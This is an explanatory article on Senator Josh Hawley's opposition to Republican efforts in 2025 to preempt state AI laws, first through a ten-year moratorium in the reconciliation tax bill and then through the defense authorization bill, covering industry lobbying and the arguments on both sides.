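# Josh Hawley's opposition to overriding state AI laws through the 2026 US defense bill

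## The failed moratorium of summer 2025

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and former state attorney general, is a persistent critic of large technology companies. In November 2025 he attacked a plan by House Republican leaders, backed by President Donald Trump, to use the annual defense bill to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. Congressional leaders dropped the plan in early December. It was the second such attempt that year. Hawley had also opposed the first, which used Trump's tax bill and lasted from May to July.

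### Preemption and the ways through the Senate

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. When Congress uses this power to displace state rules on a subject, it is called preemption. In a mild form of preemption, Congress sets a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) gives the Clean Air Act as the model. A moratorium is a blunter form that bars states from enforcing their laws for a fixed number of years, and Congress need not put any federal rule in their place.

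AI companies wanted preemption because Congress had passed very little on AI, while states had passed many laws, including ones to restrict deepfakes, protect artists and ban algorithmic discrimination. The industry called this a "patchwork". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it would be "quite burdensome" and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework.

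Ending debate on an ordinary Senate bill takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so a standalone preemption bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, limits debate in advance, so a bill can pass with 51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy rather than the budget out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify.

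The other way is to attach the measure to a bill that Congress will pass anyway. The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets military policy and authorizes military spending, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. It still needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, but a senator who would vote against AI preemption on its own may not want to vote down the whole defense bill to stop it. That is why members keep trying to attach unrelated measures to the NDAA. In the spring of 2025, supporters of preemption had a better option, a must-pass bill that needed only a simple majority.

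### The ten-year ban in the House bill

That bill was the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee added an AI clause to it. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* that the addition surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. The House passed the bill with the clause later that month.

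AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the section's wording. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states and localities, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition could cover a fairly simple formula for screening job applicants.

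One of the two exceptions protected laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline things like permits, zoning and procurement. Such a law could not place substantive requirements on AI systems (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or taxation) unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems identically. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The drafters linked these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading the exception did not cover a law that treated AI exactly like other software unless its main purpose was also to promote AI.

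The other exception covered any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state could still prosecute people under a criminal deepfake statute, but it could not enforce a civil rule written for AI developers.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the clause's main supporters, said its drafters had written it to satisfy the Byrd Rule. Republican senators were less sure. John Cornyn of Texas thought it sounded like a policy change and would probably not survive.

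Hawley opposed the ban before the procedural question was settled. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," he told NOTUS in *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*. He called the ban terrible policy and said he had thought Republicans were the party of individual rights. He argued that people have a right to protect their personally identifiable information, that artists have a right to protect their songs or writing, and that the ban would stop state laws from securing those rights.

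Hawley's argument differs from the states' rights argument that many other opponents made. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who joined the Republican opposition in June, told Privacy Daily that he did not much like Washington telling states what to do on any issue (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025). Paul's view implies opposing nearly any federal preemption, whereas Hawley's leaves room for a strong federal law that gives people the same protections. Hawley complained in May that the House was offering no such law.

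### Cruz's version and the broadband money

On June 5, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a rewrite of the provision meant to get past the Byrd Rule. It replaced the flat ban with a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Cruz's text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and required any state that wanted a share to pause its AI rules for ten years. The text also lacked the House's exception for criminal laws, according to Alvarez, who warned that it could have blocked a Utah statute on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

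Within a day, Hawley's spokesperson confirmed to Roll Call (*Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, 2025) that the senator would draft an amendment with Democrats to remove the language, and would force a vote if it was still there when the bill reached the floor. A week later Hawley named Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as his partner. Reconciliation made the threat credible because any senator can offer unlimited amendments during the "vote-a-rama", the marathon of votes at the end of the process.

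Meanwhile, a dispute grew over how much money the condition put at risk. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake, because the program was optional and a state that preferred to keep regulating AI could stay out. His committee's staff said the condition would also apply to any BEAD money the government had not yet obligated, or legally committed. But the agency in charge of BEAD had announced in December 2024 that it had obligated all of the program's money, which suggested that the original $42 billion was safe.

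Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said this did not settle the matter, because the government could take its commitments back. In her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she pointed to a paragraph that would let the agency cancel existing obligations and attach the AI condition when it awarded the money again. LawAI, a legal research institute, also found that the wording applied to the full $42.45 billion. Other parts of the text applied only to states that accepted new money after the bill became law, but the paragraph on withdrawing grants covered any state found out of compliance. On this reading, a state could accept a small sum from the new fund, enforce an AI law some years later, and lose its whole broadband grant. The wording supports Cantwell better than Cruz, though how a Commerce Department would have used the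 power is unknown.

The parliamentarian at first approved the provision. Her ruling, announced on June 21, meant that it needed only a simple majority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). By then Cruz's text called the moratorium a "temporary pause". On June 25 he issued another revision, which specified that participating states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection laws. The next day senators said that the parliamentarian had reopened her review, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the problem was which funds the condition affected.

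Hawley called the new review "unusual but wonderful" in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). He conceded that a narrower provision might be easier to accept, but asked, "why are we doing this at all? I want to regulate."

Hawley also pressed his fellow Republicans. That week Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's most vocal Republican critic, sent Senate Majority Leader John Thune a letter opposing it. Two people familiar with the effort told The Texas Tribune that Hawley had signed the letter, and PYMNTS listed Blackburn, Hawley and Paul as the signers. On former Trump aide Steve Bannon's podcast, Hawley vowed to get the moratorium removed on the Senate floor if it was not dropped from the bill sooner.

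The conservative activist Mike Davis had used Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and defeat what he called "AI amnesty" for the biggest technology companies. Davis told the Associated Press that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported the moratorium, as did Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Besides objecting to a patchwork of state laws, supporters mainly argued that American companies could not win a race with China while complying with 50 sets of rules. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove the provision. Missouri's governor was one of them, so Hawley was now on the same side as the Republican leadership of his own state.

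Cruz was increasingly at risk of losing the provision. If all 47 Democrats voted to strip it, only four Republicans would need to join them, and The Texas Tribune listed four as its most ardent Republican opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Cruz tried to win back Blackburn, the most prominent of the four, and on Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with him to cut the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing AI rules that protect children, creators and other vulnerable people. For a day, the deal looked as if it might work. Hawley's office would not comment on whether he still planned to try to remove the language, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025).

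Advocacy groups immediately attacked the new text. Axios (2025) reported that they told Blackburn Tennessee would lose its own protections for children and artists because of a loophole in it. Cantwell said the text gave AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation. Late on Monday, Blackburn withdrew her support and called the language of her own amendment "unacceptable". She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then joined Cantwell, Susan Collins of Maine and Ed Markey of Massachusetts on an amendment to delete the AI section.

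The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment to remove the provision early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Hawley was therefore among the 99, though he had been preparing a different amendment with Blumenthal. The Congressional Record on GovInfo does not list him among the senators who joined Blackburn's amendment as cosponsors that day.

Accounts differ on which version of the moratorium the senators struck. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) describes the final form as a five-year freeze. But the legislative record in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) shows that Cruz formally offered the five-year compromise on July 1 and that it was then withdrawn, leaving the ten-year version in the bill.

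The 99–1 vote is poor evidence that nearly all senators oppose preemption, though people have cited it as proof ever since. Cruz, who had written the provision and fought for it for a month, voted to delete it. Without Blackburn's support he no longer had the votes, so he proposed adopting her amendment by voice vote, which would have recorded no names. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios (2025). Senators who liked the moratorium then had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, since it was already going to fail, and they would have gone on record against child safety groups and a majority of Republican governors. Mike Rounds of South Dakota had said in May that he supported the concept, and Bernie Moreno of Ohio had said that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states", but both voted to delete the provision. Alvarez also concludes that the provision failed because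 of its drafting and the contortions that reconciliation required, not because nearly all senators opposed it. Her think tank, the Center for American Progress, opposed the ban and had every reason to emphasize the margin.

The Republicans who had committed themselves before the roll call give a better estimate of the real opposition. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson had objected in public, Rick Scott of Florida had said that states should be free to innovate, and reporters expected Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote no. Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska signed on to Blackburn's amendment. Together with the Democrats, these eight made about 55 votes, enough to remove a ten-year ban. Some of them were less firmly opposed than Hawley, though. Johnson's stated complaint was that a decade "might be a little long". Cruz insisted on the floor that the five-year deal would have passed easily if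 Blackburn had kept supporting it, a claim that can't be disproved because the Senate never voted on that deal.

Trump signed the tax bill on July 4 without the AI provision. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee where the ban began, was already promising another try. "We're still gonna work it," he said, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Outside reconciliation, a new version would need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven Democrats. Its backers could try to get those votes by attaching it to a bill that Democrats were going to vote for anyway.

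## The push to use the defense bill, November 2025

By November, the NDAA was the obvious bill to use for preemption. "The NDAA is the last train leaving the station in 2025," the technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich said in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). The House and Senate had each passed a version without preemption language, MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that fought the plan. But the chambers still had to merge their versions, and leaders often add unrelated measures at that stage. Leaders hoped to reach a deal before Thanksgiving, November 27, and hold final votes in early December, according to Lima-Strong's *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025).

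### Scalise, Trump and the Thanksgiving talks

On Monday, November 17, Punchbowl News asked House Majority Leader Steve Scalise about technology policy in the NDAA. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said of preempting state AI laws, and recalled that Republicans had already tried it in Trump's tax bill. House leaders had kept quiet about a second attempt until then, according to the Punchbowl story. The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) reproduces much of that story. The reporters thought preemption would be very hard to pass because it needed support from some of the members who had killed the summer moratorium, and because leaders don't like add-ons that lose votes for the defense bill.

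Trump endorsed the idea on Truth Social the next evening. He wrote that overregulation by the states threatened the boom in AI investment, that some states were trying to build "Woke AI", and that China would "easily catch us" unless the country had one federal standard. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he urged (quoted in Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). He did not say what the standard should contain. The summer moratorium had contained no standard, so it was unclear from the post whether Trump wanted federal rules for AI or only an end to the state ones.

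David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Scalise were leading the drive, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Their main concern was new regulation in New York and California. Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate's summer version, joined Scalise in seeking support on Capitol Hill for preemption language, according to an Axios report that Adams (2025) cites. The White House was also considering an executive order against state AI laws, but by November 20 it looked likely to be delayed, which put more pressure on Congress to act.

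Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, soon came out against the plan. He said the defense committees customarily add outside measures when the "four corners" agree, meaning the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. He told Politico he would oppose this measure because he understood that they did not agree on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. One of the four was Senator Maria Cantwell, who had fought the moratorium all summer.

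The White House and its allies kept pushing through the Thanksgiving recess. In *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, Everett (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who said House Republican leaders wanted the language in the bill at Trump's request. But on December 1, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said the proposal had not reached the leadership level, according to S&P Global (2025). The next day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was still looking for "something that works but preserves states' rights". Rogers planned to release the finished bill two days later.

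### What was in the proposal

Nobody published a text, and press accounts of the drafts differ widely. Multiple sources told Axios that several proposals were circulating on November 20, from limited preemption to language that mirrored California's new AI law (*Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*). That law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal copy would have applied California's rules nationwide and presumably stopped other states from writing different ones.

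Politico reported that Republican leaders might combine preemption with rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. In late November, a source said in TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* that negotiators were trying to narrow the preemption so that states might keep authority over children's safety and transparency. A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal mentions proposals to replace the state laws with a narrow set of federal standards. But Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), written after the plan failed, says it would have overridden most state AI laws without a new federal framework.

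These accounts may all be accurate, since there were several drafts and they kept changing, but the practical differences between them were large. SB 53 is mostly a transparency law, so a version that spared transparency might have left in place one of the laws the push was meant to stop. The version in the later Axios account would probably have overridden it. How long any version would have lasted is also unclear. Much of the press called the proposal a moratorium, out of habit from the summer, but its backers never announced a number of years. Outsiders could not check the wording behind opponents' claim that the plan would wipe out child protection laws, or behind Thune's claim that it would preserve states' rights.

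### The companies and their money

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, according to Insurance Journal. In their own statements, they had often asked for something narrower than a ban on state AI laws.

Google urged the White House in March 2025 to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Frontier AI means the most advanced models, so this would not cover, for example, a state law on election deepfakes. In an OpenAI submission that same month, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI developers would share information with the federal government in return for relief from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

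OpenAI repeated the offer on October 27, three weeks before Scalise's remark. Lehane (2025) suggested that Congress preempt state laws on frontier safety for companies that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. He also wrote that states could be useful "laboratories for democracy" on child safety, AI literacy and job training. That role for states is hard to reconcile with overriding most state AI laws, though it would fit some of the narrower drafts.

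Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI startups, argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that the federal government should take over lawmaking on the design, construction and performance of AI models. Meta focused on state politics and in September started a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It told CIO Dive that the growing patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) that the company was investing "tens of millions" of dollars to elect friendly state candidates from both parties.

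Of the leading AI developers, Anthropic objected most clearly to preemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ten-year moratorium in June as shortsighted and overbroad (Edwards, *In 10 years, all bets are off*, 2025). The company does not appear to have taken a public position on the NDAA plan itself. In 2026, it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Anthropic would therefore accept preemption if it came with such a law, but not a moratorium alone.

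The largest political operation on the industry's side was a different super PAC, Leading the Future, which started in the summer of 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, the investor Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In October it set up a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, to run ads about policy instead of candidates. The affiliate does not have to disclose its donors, and it planned to spend at least $10 million on ads by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

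On November 18, the day of Trump's post, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, shared a picture of himself at the White House. The following Monday, as Congress left for Thanksgiving, the two groups launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. They planned television and online ads and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to a memo described in CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Hawley blamed the industry's money for the plan's return. The timing shows that the groups and the White House were pursuing the same goal at the same time, but Republican leaders had wanted preemption since the spring, before Leading the Future existed.

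The super PAC had also chosen its first target for the 2026 elections, Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who was running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill to make the largest AI companies adopt safety plans. Defeating him could warn legislators in other states, whatever Congress did with the NDAA. Build American AI still had about $50 million in August 2026, well after the NDAA fight, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

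### The case for preemption

The campaign publicly asked for a national framework. Leamer told Semafor that Congress should pass one because "approximately 1,200 distinct AI proposals and laws" in the states would be a disaster for the economy. But he confirmed to TechCrunch that his group supported preemption without any new federal consumer protections for AI. He thought existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough, and that courts could deal with harms after they occurred. Many people who accepted the argument for a single national rule rejected the argument for having few rules.

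Leamer's figure of 1,200 combines proposed bills with enacted laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills never pass. By November, 38 states had adopted a little over 100 AI laws that year, many of them on deepfakes, disclosure or the government's own use of AI, and one study found that 69 percent of these imposed no requirements on AI developers, according to TechCrunch. That leaves about thirty new laws with duties for developers. That count excludes laws from earlier years, and companies that want to be ready for new laws also have to track bills before they pass. Still, "1,200" far overstates the number of binding rules.

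Supporters worried most about startups. a16z argues that a small company that has to change its product for a new state law must take engineers away from building and selling it, while a large platform can absorb the work. Different laws in many states multiply that work and may protect the biggest companies from competition. Meraz (2025), of the startup Zella Life, and other founders told Congress in May that a patchwork of state laws would "break" businesses like theirs. They supported a moratorium as a reset and hoped Congress would then quickly write clear national standards.

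The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. Andreessen Horowitz concedes in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. S&P Global explains that the savings would come from cheaper procurement and from tax revenue in an AI-driven productivity boom. The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws would slow that boom, which is the point in dispute.

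The startup argument also applies poorly to the laws that Sacks and Scalise most wanted to stop. New York's RAISE Act was aimed at the largest AI companies, and California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These laws would affect a startup that builds on someone else's model only indirectly. A law like Colorado's, which covers businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, would be a greater concern for such a startup.

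OpenAI made the most careful version of the argument about China. Lehane wrote in March that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so they burden only the American side of the race. That asymmetry is real, but nobody has shown that state laws had meaningfully slowed an American lab, and OpenAI's own October filing, which was mostly about electricity, suggests that other things matter more. China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and Lehane called closing this gap the priority.

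Supporters argued more convincingly that one state could end up setting AI policy for the whole country. An AI developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, and voters in Texas would then live under a law that Californians wrote. During the summer fight, Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote that no one state should get to decide AI policy for all the others. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), restraining outlier states was one of three main goals when Congress preempted state laws on earlier technologies, along with preventing a fragmented market and drawing on federal expertise.

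If California in effect sets the rule for everyone, companies face one demanding rule rather than fifty conflicting ones, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork. The outlier states have also done less so far than the industry feared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which followed state bills through June 2026, found that the strictest frontier AI bills had failed and that the ones that became law were close to what companies already did. By July 2026, even OpenAI was praising the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common national baseline, in Lehane's post *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

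By November 2025, some moderate Democrats and Democrats in the California delegation had told Punchbowl they were interested in a federal AI law that preempted the states. But they wanted a federal standard in place before state laws were overridden, as did several conservative Republicans. No such standard was ready, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was still drafting a bill of more than 200 pages. He hoped to introduce it in December, when Congress was due to vote on the NDAA.

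## Hawley's case against the plan, and his allies

Hawley opposed the plan publicly in the same week that Scalise revealed it. He alluded to stronger industry lobbying as the reason for its return, according to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. He had made much of his case before the plan emerged. In September he complained that conservatives were out to destroy the federalism they cherish "all in the name of Big Tech", according to The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech’s Copyright Theft* (2025).

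He made his arguments at more length on December 3 on "Washington Watch", a program of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) quotes the interview extensively but wrongly implies that the provision had been in the bill and that the Senate had approved the bill without it on December 2. Neither chamber had included preemption in the version it passed, and congressional leaders did not release the negotiated text until December 7, according to an article from The Hill on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). On December 2, Scalise had only told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that Republicans were looking for another. The plan was therefore already failing when Hawley criticized it in the interview, but he expected a third attempt.

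### The industry's money

Hawley told the program that interest in a moratorium was "being driven by big tech and Silicon Valley", and that the companies were "willing to spend any amount of money on it." Bloomberg Government wrote in November that the administration and tech lobbyists were "aggressively pushing lawmakers" to use the defense bill. Its *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) attributed the effort to a "powerful coalition of tech companies" that had Sacks's backing.

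The companies had powerful partners, though. "It is the White House that is driving," Cruz told Fox News in early December. Some Republicans also had their own reasons. Jay Obernolte, who had helped lead the House effort in the spring, believed that states lacked jurisdiction to regulate AI, according to Nusca (2025), in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*.

The best reply to Hawley is that an argument can be right no matter who pays to spread it. If fifty sets of rules would put a small company out of business, they would do so whether or not Andreessen Horowitz had bought ads about the problem. Supporters of AI regulation were also raising money. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, were starting super PACs for candidates who favored it, according to NBC News Clone's copy of the NBC News article *AI becomes a political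 wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*. Carson also ran Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups fighting the NDAA plan.

Industry money helps explain why a measure that had lost 99–1 in July was back by November, but it is little evidence of whether the measure was a good idea. The money also did not always work as intended. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores boosted his campaign.

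### Deepfakes and child safety

Hawley spent most of the interview on the laws he thought the plan would eliminate. He said it would keep states and cities from "regulating and stopping deepfake porn" and from protecting children online, including their images and communications. He then claimed more broadly that under the plan "no regulation that touches AI can remain in force" in any state.

Hawley's listeners had no text to check his claim against, but it overstated the reach of even the House's ten-year ban, the broadest version on record. That ban made an exception for criminal penalties, so criminal deepfake laws would have survived, though victims' right to sue under civil deepfake laws would have been at greater risk. Cruz's June version lacked that exception and was closer to what Hawley described, but Cruz eventually exempted "tech-neutral" laws.

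Reporting on the November drafts also suggests a narrower provision. Bloomberg Government's sources said it would preempt "some state laws", and negotiators were reportedly considering an exception for children's safety. As Duball noted, Trump had said in his November 18 post that Congress could set one standard "in a way that protects children AND prevents censorship".

Some of Hawley's examples were not really about AI. He praised states for going after child traffickers online, but a state can prosecute traffickers under the same law whether or not they used AI. Laws against tracking children online are a harder case, because the House's definition of an automated decision system was so broad that it might have covered the software that sorts children into advertising categories. A civil privacy law with special rules for such software could then have been at risk.

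A conditional claim would have been easier for Hawley to defend. A broad ban could have voided many child protection laws unless Congress wrote a good exception, and nobody had published one. Adams (2025) made roughly this claim in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, writing that the provision might "possibly even render many state laws to protect children moot." House members who wrote to their leaders on December 3 also specified that they were responding to reports of a "broad moratorium". In their letter, which the Office of Representative Ross (2025) published, they warned that such a measure would wipe out state and local efforts to protect women and girls from AI-facilitated harassment and abuse.

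Hawley also had some reason to distrust promises of an exception. Blackburn had negotiated one for children in June, and advocacy groups found a loophole in it within a day. According to Weigel, the industry super PAC's nonprofit arm ran ads in November saying lawmakers needed to set AI standards to protect kids, jobs and intellectual property. Yet its director had accepted preemption with no new federal consumer protections.

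### Federalism until Congress acts

When the conversation turned to California and the fear that its rules would hold back American companies, Hawley conceded, "I'm sure that there's some crazy regulation out there." He said this was why the country has federalism and believes in "the laboratory of the states". He said the states fighting deepfakes and child exploitation were "mostly red states" with "great Republican governors", and asked why Republicans would want to undercut them.

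He gave no count to support "mostly", but Texas and Utah were good examples. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Texas had passed a law against developing or distributing AI systems that produce deepfake child pornography, and another to protect minors from online content that glorifies suicide. Utah had passed an AI consumer protection law in March 2024, before most other states. The backers of preemption were mainly worried about California and New York, but a general ban would also have applied to Texas and Utah, which made his point awkward for Republican leaders.

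The laboratory argument works best when a failed experiment hurts only the state that tried it. If AI companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, a bad California law also affects people in Missouri. Hawley did not address this problem in the interview. He could have pointed out that states sometimes fix their own mistakes. Utah, California, New York and Colorado later cut back some of their AI requirements, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. But they did so under pressure from Silicon Valley, so Hawley might not have wanted to use them as an example.

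Hawley answered the argument about China separately. In a January 2026 article in The Daily Signal, Mitchell's publication, he said that to beat China, the United States should "constrain their ability to leverage our own technology." He wanted to limit Chinese access to American semiconductors, and he had introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. Such limits could slow China down without overriding state laws, but they would not settle whether those laws were also slowing American companies.

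Unlike some of his allies, Hawley wanted Congress to set AI policy eventually. In September he asked Congress not to "kneecap our state governments from moving first" while it worked on federal rules. In December he told Fox News that he agreed with people who wanted Congress to create one standard. "And we can start by banning chat bots for minors," he said, which his GUARD Act would do for AI companions. He told Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though."

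Trump and the AI companies also said they wanted one standard, but they meant something different. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would not replace state laws on hiring software or the safety of frontier models, so companies would still face most of the differing state laws. Hawley also did not make clear in his remarks to Fox News and Semafor whether states could go further than the federal rules he wanted. If they could, his "one standard" would be a federal minimum, which is not what the industry was asking for.

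A more practical objection is that Congress might never pass a federal law, and the states would keep regulating AI indefinitely. Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who had liked the idea of a moratorium in May, told Everett that states were acting because Congress was slow. He wanted Congress to do the job instead. For Hawley, this slowness was a reason to leave the state laws alone, because they gave AI companies a strong incentive to accept a federal law in exchange for relief from state rules. A moratorium would have greatly weakened that incentive by granting the relief first.

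### Republican allies

Fox News named Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson as the three Republican senators who had banded together against the summer moratorium. All three welcomed the news that the defense bill would not include a new one, but they disagreed about what Congress should do next.

Blackburn was closest to Hawley. Her spokesperson told Fox News that she wanted a federal framework to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives", and, as she had said in the summer, she wanted it in place before any preemption. Johnson doubted that Congress should be writing rules at all. "I think we'd be far better off if we passed a lot fewer laws," he said, and he worried that the real experts on AI had vested interests. He was therefore a reliable vote against a moratorium but would probably be hard to win over to Hawley's own bills.

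Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia made the purest states' rights argument, writing on X that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else for the benefit of their state." Taken literally, this would rule out the national standard Hawley wanted, at least if the standard overrode state law.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that preemption "takes away our sovereignty" and that sneaking it into the defense bill insulted voters, according to NBC News Clone's *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, another copied NBC article. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas sounded more like Hawley and told Congress to drop the plan and "protect our kids and communities". She sounded more cautious by early December, when The Daily Signal asked about the plan's return. Her office replied that she "supports President Trump's leadership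 to unleash American AI dominance" and wanted to work with him to beat China and protect Americans, but it did not repeat her objection to preemption, according to Adams. She may not have changed her mind, but Trump's support may have made the plan harder for her to criticize. In the summer, Trump had made no direct public statement about the moratorium.

Steve Bannon attacked the plan and said on his podcast that its backers wanted to slip it into a huge must-pass bill "in the dark of night" to avoid a discussion. He often said that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill took more regulation than running an AI company. He was also very worried about jobs and saw a fight between populists and the "broligarchs" of the tech industry. Hawley's complaint about Silicon Valley's money fits this view, but Bannon went further, calling AI perhaps "the most dangerous thing we're dealing with right now."

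Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming offered a compromise, telling Semafor that there should be "a base standard that applies nationally" but that Congress should let states go further if they wanted to. She gave the example of Tennessee's law protecting singers' voices and likenesses. She thought AI itself might one day solve this problem by detecting fakes, but that Congress should respect the state's law until then.

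Lummis was friendlier to the industry than Hawley was, and said she wanted a floor that would let AI reach its full civilian potential. But a floor would have done little for a company worried mainly about fifty sets of rules, because every state could still add its own requirements. Her position later moved toward preemption. "I'm normally a states' rights girl," she told Raw Story in 2026, but she said AI was a matter of interstate commerce and that she now accepted "some base level of federal preemption". She acknowledged that senators did not agree on what that level should be.

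### Democrats and state officials

Republican critics could embarrass their leaders, but Democrats had enough votes to block the bill in the Senate if they stayed united. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the measure "a poison pill" within hours of Scalise's remark and wrote that "we will block it." Three days later, Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey of Massachusetts sent a letter asking fellow Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the whole NDAA if it included a moratorium. "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law," they wrote, according to Axios.

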